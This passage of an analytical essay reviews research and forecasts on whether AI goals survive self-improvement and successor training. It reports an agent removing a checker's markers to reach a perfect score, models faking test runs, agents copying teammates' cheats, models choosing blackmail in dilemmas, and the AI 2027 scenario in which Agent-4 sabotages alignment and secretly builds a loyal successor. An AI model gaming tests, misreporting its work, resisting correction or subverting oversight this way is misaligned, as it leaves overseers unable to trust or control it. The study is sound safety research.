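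The experiment is weak evidence of goal preservation because the weights never changed. The same model wrote every prompt in a run, and training had already inclined it towards certain values. If one prompt left out honesty, the model could put it back in the next. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values outside the experiment, and each model's final prompts matched its own answers better than they matched any other model's answers. A chain of newly trained successors might have nothing to restore a value that one generation had lost.

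Stroganov also measured the content of the prompts rather than the models' behavior. A model can write itself an instruction to be honest and still answer confidently when it lacks the information.

The instruction changed some things that don't appear in the list of shared values. When models wrote prompts to become better, an average of 99% of the prompts mentioned a user, compared with only 31% when they wrote prompts to become happier. By the tenth round of one happiness run, GPT-4o had stopped referring to itself as an AI. Whoever defines "better" can therefore change the purpose of a system's instructions, even if the instructions still contain words such as "honesty".

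The experiment did not threaten the models' values, so it could not show whether the models would defend them. In other research, a model acted to keep its values when researchers told it that training would change them.

### Knowing when to stop

Whether a model stopped rewriting its prompt depended more on the model than on the instruction. The table shows the number of runs, out of three, in which each model said it had finished.

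| Model | No goal | Become happier | Become better | Total out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The instruction still had a large effect on Grok-4 and GPT-5.1. With only three runs in each cell, one different result would change a rate by about 33 percentage points, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

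The rounds in GPT-4o's 101-round run changed very little, so the run is weaker evidence than it seems that values can survive a long chain. Stroganov took pairs of consecutive prompts, had the model answer a test question under each, and asked the same model to pick the better answer without being told which prompt had produced it. A choice counted only if the model made it again when the order of the answers was reversed. In 20 comparisons spread over the run, GPT-4o never picked the same answer in both orders. Each new prompt came with a confident description of its improvements, but one revision mostly replaced adjectives.

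Answers under GPT-5.1's new prompts lost eight comparisons and won three, and seven were undecided. Claude Opus 4.5's new prompts won seven of ten, mostly on the first change. These comparisons show whether a model can distinguish between its versions, but not whether an outside judge would consider one better.

The models wrote 631 notes justifying their changes or decisions to stop. They never considered in these notes that an apparent improvement might be due to chance, even though they usually relied on one conversation per test. The formal results on goal preservation assume an agent that can accurately compare its successor with itself, which these models often could not do.

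### Measuring drift from one round to the next

Sahoo and colleagues tried to quantify drift in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using 63 programming problems, 63 mathematics problems and 63 questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in the meaning of the model's answers (weighted 0.38), their statistical distribution (0.29), their structure (0.21) and their vocabulary (0.12). They learned these weights from a small set of examples in which people had judged whether drift had occurred.

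SAHOO stops work on a task if the index exceeds 0.44, if an answer satisfies none of the rules, if the risk of undoing earlier gains becomes too high, or if quality barely changes for three rounds in a row.

| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
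| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Truthfulness improved least, and all 170 rule violations were failures of truthfulness, including 91 fabrications and 48 overconfident answers. Programming rules, such as a ban on certain software libraries, are easy to state and check, but it is harder to check whether an answer claims more than the model knows. A self-improving system may therefore follow rules about code much more reliably than rules about honesty.

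Despite its name, the index does not measure goals. If a model corrects its answer for the capital of Australia from Sydney to Canberra, the meaning changes but the model's goal may stay the same. If a model changes "the test failed" to "the test passed", only one word changes, but this could signal a serious change in what the model pursues. The averages are also low partly because SAHOO stops any task whose drift exceeds the limit.

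Sahoo and colleagues also report contradictory numbers. They say in one place that 27.5% of tasks settled within the 20-round limit and in another that 91.5% did. Their total of 3,780 rounds would require all 189 tasks to have run for 20 rounds, although most reportedly settled after about eight. Stopping at a fixed limit is still a useful idea, but these numbers are a poor basis for estimating how fast goals drift.

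### How the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed its test

In 80 rounds of self-modification, the coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine raised their best score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from open-source software. The agents' underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. The agents improved the tools around it, for example by letting it edit part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and having it make several attempts and choose the best.

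The improved harness also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness scored 19% and the improved one 59.5%. One model can therefore develop a harness that makes another much more capable, whatever goals the second model has. Zhang and colleagues kept the agents in isolated environments and found no sign of malicious behaviour, but they did not test the agents' goals.

In a separate run of 150 rounds, the researchers asked the system to fix a different fault. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests and that they had all passed, when it had not run anything. To detect this, the researchers had the harness put a special marker in the log each time the model used a tool. If the marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use.

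The best possible score was 2. One agent reached 1.67 after its predecessors had tried methods such as deleting the imitated results. Another scored 2 after only two changes to its code, but it left the fault in place and removed the markers the checker needed to detect imitation, despite an instruction not to change them.

We cannot tell from this whether the agent was trying to cheat. A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a more structured format, a normal change for a programmer to make. A process that selects agents by score would favour the change either way. Self-improvement can therefore spread a way of beating the test even if no model in the chain has that goal.

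The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and such gaming was more common when they left it visible. But an agent can still break a hidden test by accident or find a weakness in it through trial and error. People noticed this case by reading the code behind a perfect score, which would be much harder if thousands of agents were making changes at once.

### When the test changes too

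The scoring rule stayed the same throughout that run. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose evaluation metric evolves along with their skills. Their system, Double Ratchet, builds the metric from small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. It keeps combinations of detectors that agree with ten reference examples. A separate set of examples, not used to build the metric, provides another check.

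Double Ratchet achieved 88–110% of the improvement the same agents made with correct answers or the best available scoring guide. For example, if correct answers would have raised a success rate from 50% to 60%, Double Ratchet would have raised it to between 58.8% and 61%. The tasks were programming, database queries and report writing, so the experiment measured the quality of the agents' work, not their goals.

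According to Pu and colleagues, the metric for reports became useless as a detector without the safeguards that tied it to fixed reference points. It passed almost everything, while a separate score for the agents' skills went up. Anyone watching only that score would have thought the system was improving.

The agents' skills also came to game the scoring guide for reports. An independent judge caught this, and adding one detector fixed it. After the fix, a judge compared new reports with the original ones and preferred the new report in 77% of the pairs where it reached a decision.

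This supports checking every version against something the system cannot change. It is less clear how to choose ten examples that represent honesty, or any other value that applies in situations the developers have not imagined.

Tests can also become less useful even when their wording stays the same. Pu and colleagues describe experiments in which models trained to satisfy a lie detector sometimes learned to evade it. They also report that model-written code reviews can become more favourable as the code gets worse. Both results still look like measures of honesty or quality, but the tests now reward different behaviour.

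### Memory, further training and short experiments

A model's behaviour can change even if its weights do not. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a web-browsing agent based on GPT-4o kept memories of earlier tasks. Memories of ordinary tasks it had carried out made unsafe actions more likely, while memories of refusals made them less likely but also led the agent to refuse more legitimate requests. The agent's experience changed how it balanced completing a task against avoiding harm, even though nobody had given it a new goal.

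Training that changes the weights can have side effects. After further training on harmless data, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 complied with more harmful requests. Over three rounds of training on news text, Llama 3.1 8B's political bias grew more when the text was generated than when it was real. Repeated training resembles a chain of successor models more closely than rewriting a prompt does, but a political leaning in news text is much simpler than a final goal.

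Three rounds are also too few to detect a slow loss. If each round had a 1% chance of removing a value, 97% of three-round experiments would find no loss. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.1% per round, researchers would need about 3,000 independent rounds without a loss, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. They could spread these rounds over many short chains, but would then miss any risk that appears only after changes have built up.

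Longer experiments mainly measure ability. In Pu and colleagues' review, studies of systems that reuse a revised method of improvement focus more on capability gains than on whether limits on behaviour survive. A better experiment would apply an original and a revised method of improvement to the same model, let each produce several successors, and compare the successors' behaviour on tests that neither method could alter.

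### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is a more direct reason for concern about successors. Cloud and colleagues identified it in 2025 in experiments where one model, the teacher, produced training data for another, the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example in which researchers tell the teacher that it is obsessed with cats, have it continue a list of numbers such as 845, 778 and 982, and train the student only on the resulting numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student then sometimes chooses cats.

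Researchers have found subliminal learning in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, though it does not happen every time. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical setup in which the teacher and the student start as the same model. An extra instruction gives the teacher the trait, and the researchers filter out any output that visibly refers to it. They then train the student on 10,000 of the remaining examples and test it with 50 questions about its preferences.

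Subliminal learning happens partly because a trait can change which numbers a teacher model tends to choose. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested this on small models by counting how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then replacing all the numbers in the training data with random draws from those frequencies. This removed any information in the order of the numbers, but the new data still produced 40–92% of the original effect.

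A filter for words about cats will miss a pattern like this. For number lists, developers could compare the frequencies with those from a teacher that lacks the trait. Finding a similar pattern in millions of programs or mathematical solutions would be much harder, because many other things affect what the teacher writes.

Testing a student model for its teacher's trait may not show everything the student has learned from it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures every combination of teacher trait and student trait, and finds that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. If a predecessor flatters users and its successor learns to avoid disagreeing with them, for example, a test for flattery could miss the change.

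Researchers do not yet know how widely the effect applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable weights to a model and leaves the original ones fixed. If this is right, full retraining may not transfer traits in the same way. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily determine whether its models are an exception to this explanation.

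The finding is most relevant to a successor that starts from its predecessor's weights and trains on its output, because that setup resembles the experiments. It is weaker evidence about a successor with a new architecture that learns from many sources. The experiments also used instructions to give the teacher simple preferences for animals or colours. They do not show that a complex final goal could pass through unrelated data, or that a teacher could send one on purpose.

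Subliminal learning could preserve good traits as well as bad ones. Developers already pass on some traits openly, as when Kutasov and colleagues trained models on answers that Claude had written while thinking about its values. But with subliminal learning, people could inspect and approve every example and still not know what the successor would inherit.

### When AI agents do the alignment research

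Successors may also depend on alignment methods that AI agents have developed. In an Anthropic project from April 2026, agents working on a safety research problem recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%. For example, if a method started with a score of 60 and the target was 80, recovering 97% of the gap would bring the score to 79.4, and recovering 23% would bring it to 64.6.

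The agents had a large advantage on a problem with a clear score, but their success did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The methods from Anthropic's later work on ten known faults did carry over to larger models. Both projects tested research methods and the resulting models, but not whether the agents would pass on their own goals.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues warn that success of this kind may mislead. One possible reason is that agents can try far more ideas than people can. Suppose none of the ideas works, but random error gives the measured scores a standard deviation of about 2 points. On average, the best of two attempts will appear about 1 point better than it is, and the best of 100 about 5 points better. Testing the winner on new problems removes this bias, but a test on large models would be needed to detect a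 method that works only because of a peculiarity of small ones.

Agents may also make the same mistakes as the systems that check them. Pu and colleagues describe a setup in which one model writes problems, another solves them, and the two increasingly agree on wrong answers. If similar models designed a successor's training and judged the result, their agreement would be weak evidence that the successor was honest.

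Many alignment questions have no score. Developers can measure how often a model lies about facts they know, but not how often it would lie about facts nobody can check. An agent might argue persuasively that its successor would be honest in those cases, and people would have to find any mistake by examining the argument, because no score would fall if it were wrong.

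## If improvement comes from many systems rather than one

Good and Omohundro pictured a single machine that improves itself and has one set of goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that an intelligence explosion could happen without such a machine. If that is right, superintelligence, like an economy, may not have a single set of goals.

Drexler started with the research and development that produces AI systems. It involves many technical tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. The tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires a system that can do everything. If AI can automate any given set of human tasks, it can automate these too, in any order. Better training algorithms then produce better chip-design tools, and better chips speed up the search for algorithms. The loop Good described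 would run through the whole research process, without any system having to rewrite itself.

A self-transforming agent would also be a poor way to get the same result. Someone would have to fit every research skill into one tightly integrated system, which is harder than building separate tools, and Drexler saw no gain in performance that would justify the extra difficulty. For example, a developer of self-driving cars can collect data from a fleet that drives millions of miles a day, use it to train and test a new version of the software, and send that version to every car. A car that rewrote its own software could learn only from its own trips.

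Drexler called the end point comprehensive AI services. Together, the services could do whatever a general intelligence could, including developing new services when people ask for them.

### Narrow objectives and the institutions behind them

Each service would have a bounded objective. A translation system receives a text, produces a translation and then stops. It may need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but developers who optimise it for quality and efficiency will push it to use all its computation for translating. Acquiring resources or resisting shutdown would make it worse at translating. Drexler drew on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, arguing that even a superintelligent system can have a goal as limited as finishing one translation.

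The people and institutions that order the services would set the larger direction. Drexler expected human organisations to pursue resources and self-preservation with the help of AI, even if no service pursued them. If two rival banks used the same planning service, it would help each take customers from the other, so inspecting the software would not reveal an overall goal. To predict the outcome, we would need to know what the banks want and what the law lets them do. Drexler did not think this arrangement was safe in itself, and warned of criminal use, destabilising weapons and economic disruption.

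Giving a system a narrow objective does not guarantee that it will respect limits outside its task. The Claude models that broke into real computer systems, for example, were working on bounded security tests.

### Machines have long helped to improve machines

Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* applies a similar idea to the whole economy. The newest tools have always helped people build the next ones, so machines that design machines would continue a familiar process. Vinding borrows the example of Intel from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its chips on computers, and faster chips let those computers run better simulations and take over more of the design work. The company improves itself this way, yet its growth slowed as it got larger.

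Vinding doubts that human programmers are the main bottleneck. If a million times as many agents suddenly started writing software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back, and relieving those shortages would take the work of the whole economy. An intelligence explosion would therefore depend on whether the economy could also grow explosively. Vinding also notes that most machines that harvest or use energy already reach 15 to 40% of their maximum possible efficiency. Even one at 15% could double its efficiency fewer than three times.

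Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts recursive self-improvement by a single system for another reason. A system that works only on itself learns little about the world beyond the data it already has. Heylighen expects intelligence to grow mainly through networks of people, AI systems and scientific instruments.

The Intel example has the same weakness as Hanson's examples in his debate with Yudkowsky, because the engineers' own minds did not improve with the chips. We also can't infer much about algorithms, which Kaplan credits with most of the recent growth in AI capabilities, from the limits on engines and power stations. An AI company's research loop is also connected to the world, because its agents run experiments and learn from the results. Vinding's case is stronger for the economy as a whole, because factories and power grids could keep growing at their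 usual pace even while AI models improve twice as fast, as METR thinks Anthropic's probably do.

### Why people built agents anyway

The usual objection to Drexler is that agents are more useful than tools, so people will build them. A translation service does nothing until someone gives it a text, and an investor might prefer a system they can tell to make money and then leave alone. A company that needs forty services for one project will want an agent to coordinate them.

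Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, described how delegation could grow in small steps. In his example, a company's AI writes good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year, so the company asks it for a new campaign based on past successes. Later the company gives it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Competitors that refuse to delegate fall behind. Drexler had accepted that competition would push people to hand over fast tactical decisions. But he thought they would keep making strategic decisions themselves, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice.

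By late 2026 the objection looked largely right. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) writes that agents that plan, use tools and act with little human direction are ubiquitous in modern work, and that the use of agent teams rose sharply that year. But Drexler had expected people to build agents for particular tasks. He saw no compelling value in a general agent that transforms itself without limit. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (January 2019), he called the account "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so some of the expectations in the table are also recommendations.

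| What Drexler expected | How it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automated research tasks speed up AI progress without a self-transforming agent | Largely held at Anthropic, where METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI |
| Developers train systems centrally and release fixed versions | Mostly held, although an agent's memory and harness can change after release |
| Different services run on largely separate systems | Mostly failed, since one general model can write code, run experiments and review other work |
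| People keep the strategic decisions | Held at Anthropic, where people still decide which problems matter |
| General, self-transforming agents offer no compelling value | Untested, but general agents that carry out long tasks have proved valuable |

The failure in the third row matters most for goals. A proxy goal in a translator need not affect a programmer if the two are separate systems. But if they are the same network given different instructions, a proxy goal in its weights can influence every job it does. The many narrow objectives may then be different tasks given to a single system with one set of goals.

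Drexler kept the services model after large language models arrived. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* presents general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. Developers can still organise general models this way by giving copies separate tasks and limited information, and by having some copies check the others' work. The checks will be weaker if the copies have the same faults.

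The fourth row only weakly supports Drexler's view of incentives. Claude is still much worse than people at choosing problems, so Anthropic has had little reason to hand that work over to Claude.

### Selection as a source of goals

Drexler also left open how evolutionary pressure might produce harmful strategic behaviour in systems that nobody built as agents. Hendrycks's answer is that natural selection can work without DNA, as long as individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others.

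AI systems can meet all three conditions. Companies adapt models to different purposes, base new versions on old ones, and copy what sells. They can even copy their rivals. After Chrome took users from Internet Explorer, Microsoft shifted its efforts to another browser, Edge, which now uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks expects this process to favour "selfish" systems, meaning ones that spread their own traits at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes earn more. Other companies then copy it, and the looser rule spreads even if most developers prefer the stricter one.

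The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in support, describes how the average value of a trait changes in one round of copying:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* is a system's value for the trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves and w̄ is the average of *w*. The first term measures selection and is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term measures changes made during copying, for example when developers retrain a new version.

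Suppose half of all systems have the loose rule (*z* = 1) and leave 1.1 copies each, while the other half have the strict rule (*z* = 0) and leave 1 copy each. The first term is 0.025/1.05, so the share with the loose rule rises from 50% to 52.4% in one round. After 24 rounds it is 91%. But if developers find and correct one in eleven of the loose copies each round, the second term is large enough to stop the loose rule from spreading. Steady correction therefore outweighs modest selection, provided that developers can see what needs correcting. If they can't, they will favour systems that break the rule without showing it. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could spread.

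### Breeding or running wild

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks's three conditions apply to dogs as well as wolves. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, but people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient, and often kill aggressive ones or prevent them from breeding. Whether selection produces selfishness depends on who controls reproduction. People still decide which AI systems to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild.

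Domesticated systems in this sense can still be dangerous. People breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision, but they do not think recursive self-improvement would necessarily lead to this. An AI that planned its successors would select them with foresight, much as a breeder does, and its own goals would influence which traits it kept.

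The comparison with breeding is harder to apply to market competition, because no single breeder is in charge. Each customer may want an obedient assistant, but millions of separate choices can favour a trait that no customer would have chosen for the whole market. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can have unintended results, but deny that it must favour selfishness.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. They think AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Boudry replies in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the dangerous kind of evolution is further off than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under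 which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. This is a good reason to take inexpensive precautions now, but it isn't evidence that the danger is near.

Controlling computing power may be the most practical way for people to keep directing how AI systems evolve. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that people will at first decide which AI systems get computing resources, and so which lineages grow. Even if no AI escaped, people could lose much of that influence by giving the computers to whichever lineage made the most money and no longer asking why it did.

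*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) tests a small version of this. Each run begins with 20 agents whose prompts are altered copies of a single prompt for a service that answers arithmetic questions. When an agent goes bankrupt, it is replaced by a new one whose prompt is an altered copy from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. A trait can spread this way when it changes together with another that brings success, just as a breeder who selects for one feature may get another. The researchers designed the experiment to demonstrate such linked traits, so it does not show how often they would appear in a real market.

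### Whether plural values would persist

Heylighen also reasons from evolution but expects nearly the opposite of Hendrycks. Living things evolved a drive to survive because those without it died out, but users and developers select AI for usefulness, which favours systems that please people over systems that dominate them. Heylighen sees sycophancy as the main danger of this selection, because a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions can make them worse. Sycophancy is therefore an example of selection producing something few people would ask for.

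Heylighen also argues that a superintelligence would keep many partly conflicting values. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces about 4 × 10^88 sequences, and the real world offers far more possibilities, so no system can check them all against a single goal. People cope because many separate values, such as fear, hunger and concern for others, direct their attention to what is relevant and limit one another. Language models learn a similar mixture of values from human writing. Heylighen concludes that removing this mixture would make a system less adaptable and therefore less intelligent.

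The chess example counts against this conclusion. Chess programs pursue the single goal of winning, and they beat every human player by using shortcuts to decide which moves to examine. So a system may need many rules of thumb without needing many final goals. Heylighen's argument explains why today's language models have mixed values better than it proves that a superintelligence must have them. Still, the pressure towards consistency that Omohundro described would not necessarily remove the mixture, because one utility function can give weight to many things.

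A mixture of values also offers less protection than Heylighen suggests. He argues that language models give ethical answers by default because unethical continuations are improbable in their training text. But in Anthropic's fictional dilemmas, models from several developers sometimes chose blackmail. The mixture can include harmful values, and the situation may determine which ones a model acts on.

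### How behaviour spreads within a group

AI systems can also pass on behaviour without anyone copying or retraining them. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares learned improvements that later models or agents inherit to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. Agents that work together can pass on improvements within a generation by reading one another's work.

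Vaid tested how cheating spreads this way in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. Vaid forbade the agents to write code just to pass a test and told them to report any task they could not complete. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

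The model's weights were the same in every case, so anyone who had tested it only on its own would have badly misjudged how it behaved in a team. The "accepted" label seems to have worked partly as permission to cheat. When told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated even without a teammate's example. Among team agents with an empty record and no such message, 4 of 68 cheated. The example also taught agents how to cheat. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

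Vaid then placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. In smaller teams, the timing of the warning mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had labelled, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid also cites a Google DeepMind study in which agents reported a cheat to their group but lacked the tools to stop it spreading.

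The habit carried over only weakly to new agents. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A group's bad example may therefore fade unless something preserves it, such as a shared memory or the training data for the next model.

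These experiments were unusual in that honest work could never pass. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found Claude Opus 4.7 far more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy a teammate's cheating, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

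## Forecasts of a superintelligence's goals under each route

Forecasts of a superintelligence's goals depend on judgement about how far evidence from weaker systems applies, because nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence. Such evidence includes Vaid's experiment on whether a model copies a teammate's cheating. The most detailed forecast is Kokotajlo's AI Goals Forecast, which accompanies the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. Its imagined AI researcher, Agent-3, is not yet a superintelligence.

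### Six kinds of goal

In the scenario, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 work on AI research inside one company, and about 95% of the company's research effort goes into making its systems more capable. AI systems do nearly all the grading during training, but they use instructions that people mostly wrote, so people still decide what Agent-3 should aim at.

Kokotajlo sorts what Agent-3 might pursue into six kinds of goal:

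- what the written specification says
- what the developers intended, even where the specification says something else
- an unintended version of either, such as honesty with a conveniently loose meaning
- reward, meaning a high score in training or whatever would have earned one
- proxy goals, including instrumental goals that have become final goals
- anything else, such as a role absorbed from science fiction

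Gathering knowledge and resources helps with so many training tasks that a system might come to pursue them for their own sake. Other proxies could be much odder. An agent trained on thousands of video games might try to raise any score it sees, and a score counter in the company's chat program would then distract it from its work.

The last kind includes the possibility that an objective morality exists and that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey it. If so, developers would have to make a special effort to build a bad superintelligence, and their choice of route would hardly matter.

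Agent-3 could also combine several kinds of goal, either balancing them in every decision (a weighted mixture) or switching between them depending on the situation (an if-else mixture).

A system that can modify itself might turn an if-else mixture of goals into a weighted one because it would otherwise miss gains, which is also why it might fill gaps in its preferences. That would make it more consistent than Agent-3, but we can't infer from this which goals it would be balancing.

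### Three forecasters, three answers

Kokotajlo and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated the probability that each kind of goal would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour.

| Kind of goal or mixture | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
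| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxy goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Anything else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else mixture | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted mixture | 40% | 90% | 80% |

Each forecaster's probabilities add up to far more than 100% because several goals can feature prominently at once. For the six kinds of goal alone, the totals are 260%, 250% and 250%, which means each forecaster expects about two and a half kinds to feature prominently in Agent-3's goals. The three agree closely on this number but disagree about which kinds they will be.

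The forecasts differ widely. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that reward features prominently, while Larsen gives 5%. Lifland's estimate for the written specification is eight times Larsen's. All three had worked on the same scenario and were considering the same imagined system, but some of the gap may come from how they interpreted the categories. One forecaster might count a close substitute for reward as reward, while another might count it as a proxy.

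These figures don't measure the chance of a good outcome. Lifland's 40% for the developers' intentions, for example, includes cases in which Agent-3 also has power as a goal.

The forecasters are less sure that Agent-3's goals would stay the same in unfamiliar situations. Kokotajlo compares this to two friends with similar values who take a philosophy class and disagree strongly about strange thought experiments. Either friend might have answered differently after seeing a different film the night before. Similarly, Agent-3 could behave consistently in situations like those in its training, but unpredictably, though still competently, in others.

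On the other hand, a system's goals might settle before people hand over the research. Kokotajlo expects training to change a system's goals much more in the first tenth of the process than in the rest. Once a system understands what its developers want to see, it can show them that while keeping its own goals. The AI Futures Project compares this to a teenager who has learned to nod through a parent's lectures and is changed little by further ones. More training could then make the developers more confident without improving the system's goals.

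### From Agent-3 to Agent-5

*AI 2027* describes one way these goals could lead to a superintelligence's goals. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of AI to help build the next, while a Chinese competitor follows a few months behind. By January 2027 in the scenario, AI can at least double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was also about double, though METR measured something different.

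| System | Who develops it | What it pursues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | People, with Agent-1's help | Mostly what the specification says, with some flattery |
| Agent-3 | People, with thousands of copies of Agent-2 | Whatever looks good to OpenBrain, with honesty only where training can check it |
| Agent-4 | Mostly copies of Agent-3, with guidance from people | Progress in AI research, knowledge, influence and avoiding shutdown |
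| Agent-5 | Copies of Agent-4, with formal approval from people | Making the world safe for Agent-4 |

The forecast describes Agent-3 as having an unintended version of the specification and Agent-4 as having proxy goals. It attributes this change to training, which first teaches the system to gather information and resources because they help it be a good assistant. At first the system works out this connection each time. Doing so uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes that step and leaves the habit, which turns an instrumental goal into a final one.

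By this stage AI systems have taken over most of the development from people, but that barely changes the prediction. Copies of Agent-3 make a half-hearted attempt to align Agent-4 with the specification. They fail for much the same reasons that OpenBrain's staff failed with Agent-3. They cannot reliably tell success from failure, and the people in charge will not give up much performance for safety.

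The prediction changes when Agent-4 builds Agent-5. Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from OpenBrain's, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself while appearing to follow the specification. Agent-5 is therefore the first system whose goals differ from the specification on purpose rather than by mistake. Since the specification is no longer evidence of Agent-5's goals, an observer would have to know what Agent-4 wants and how good it is at alignment to predict them. Bostrom's idea of predicting goals from the designer's competence still works here, with an AI as the designer.

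According to the AI Futures Project, Agent-4 has many conflicting drives and does not know which of them are its real goals. It postpones that question and gives Agent-5 a single goal of gathering power and removing threats so that Agent-4 can keep growing in whatever way it wants. Agent-4 creates Agent-5 by learning how its own network works and rewriting much of it as readable code.

Agent-5 is therefore much more consistent than the systems that people trained, as Omohundro would have predicted. But he expected a system to repair its own conflicting preferences, whereas Agent-4 leaves its conflicts unresolved and builds a successor that doesn't share them. Even an observer who knew Agent-5's goal exactly would have to understand Agent-4's conflicting drives to know what Agent-5 would eventually do with the world.

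People never formally give up control in this story. When Agent-3 finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain later decides, after debate, to deploy Agent-5. The process still counts as deliberate design in that people write the specification and accept each version, but they no longer know what they are accepting.

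### What happens when people take development back

In the scenario's other ending, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, brings in dozens of outside researchers and questions isolated copies of it until their stories contradict each other. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down. The first replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English instead of in vectors that people cannot read. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

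In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Safer-1 is still misaligned because its training rewards much the same behaviour as Agent-4's did. But the researchers can now read its thoughts and compare them with the specification. They train a series of models, changing the method to fix the problems they find in each, until one, Safer-2, has the intended goals. Safer-2 then begins to develop Safer-3.

AI systems do most of the improving in both endings. The outcomes differ because in one ending people find out what goals a system has before they let it design its successor.

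Even then, OpenBrain's specification is vague about whose orders an obedient AI should follow, so the committee rewrites it to put its own joint decisions first. A superintelligence could have exactly the goals its designers wrote down and still serve a very small group of people.

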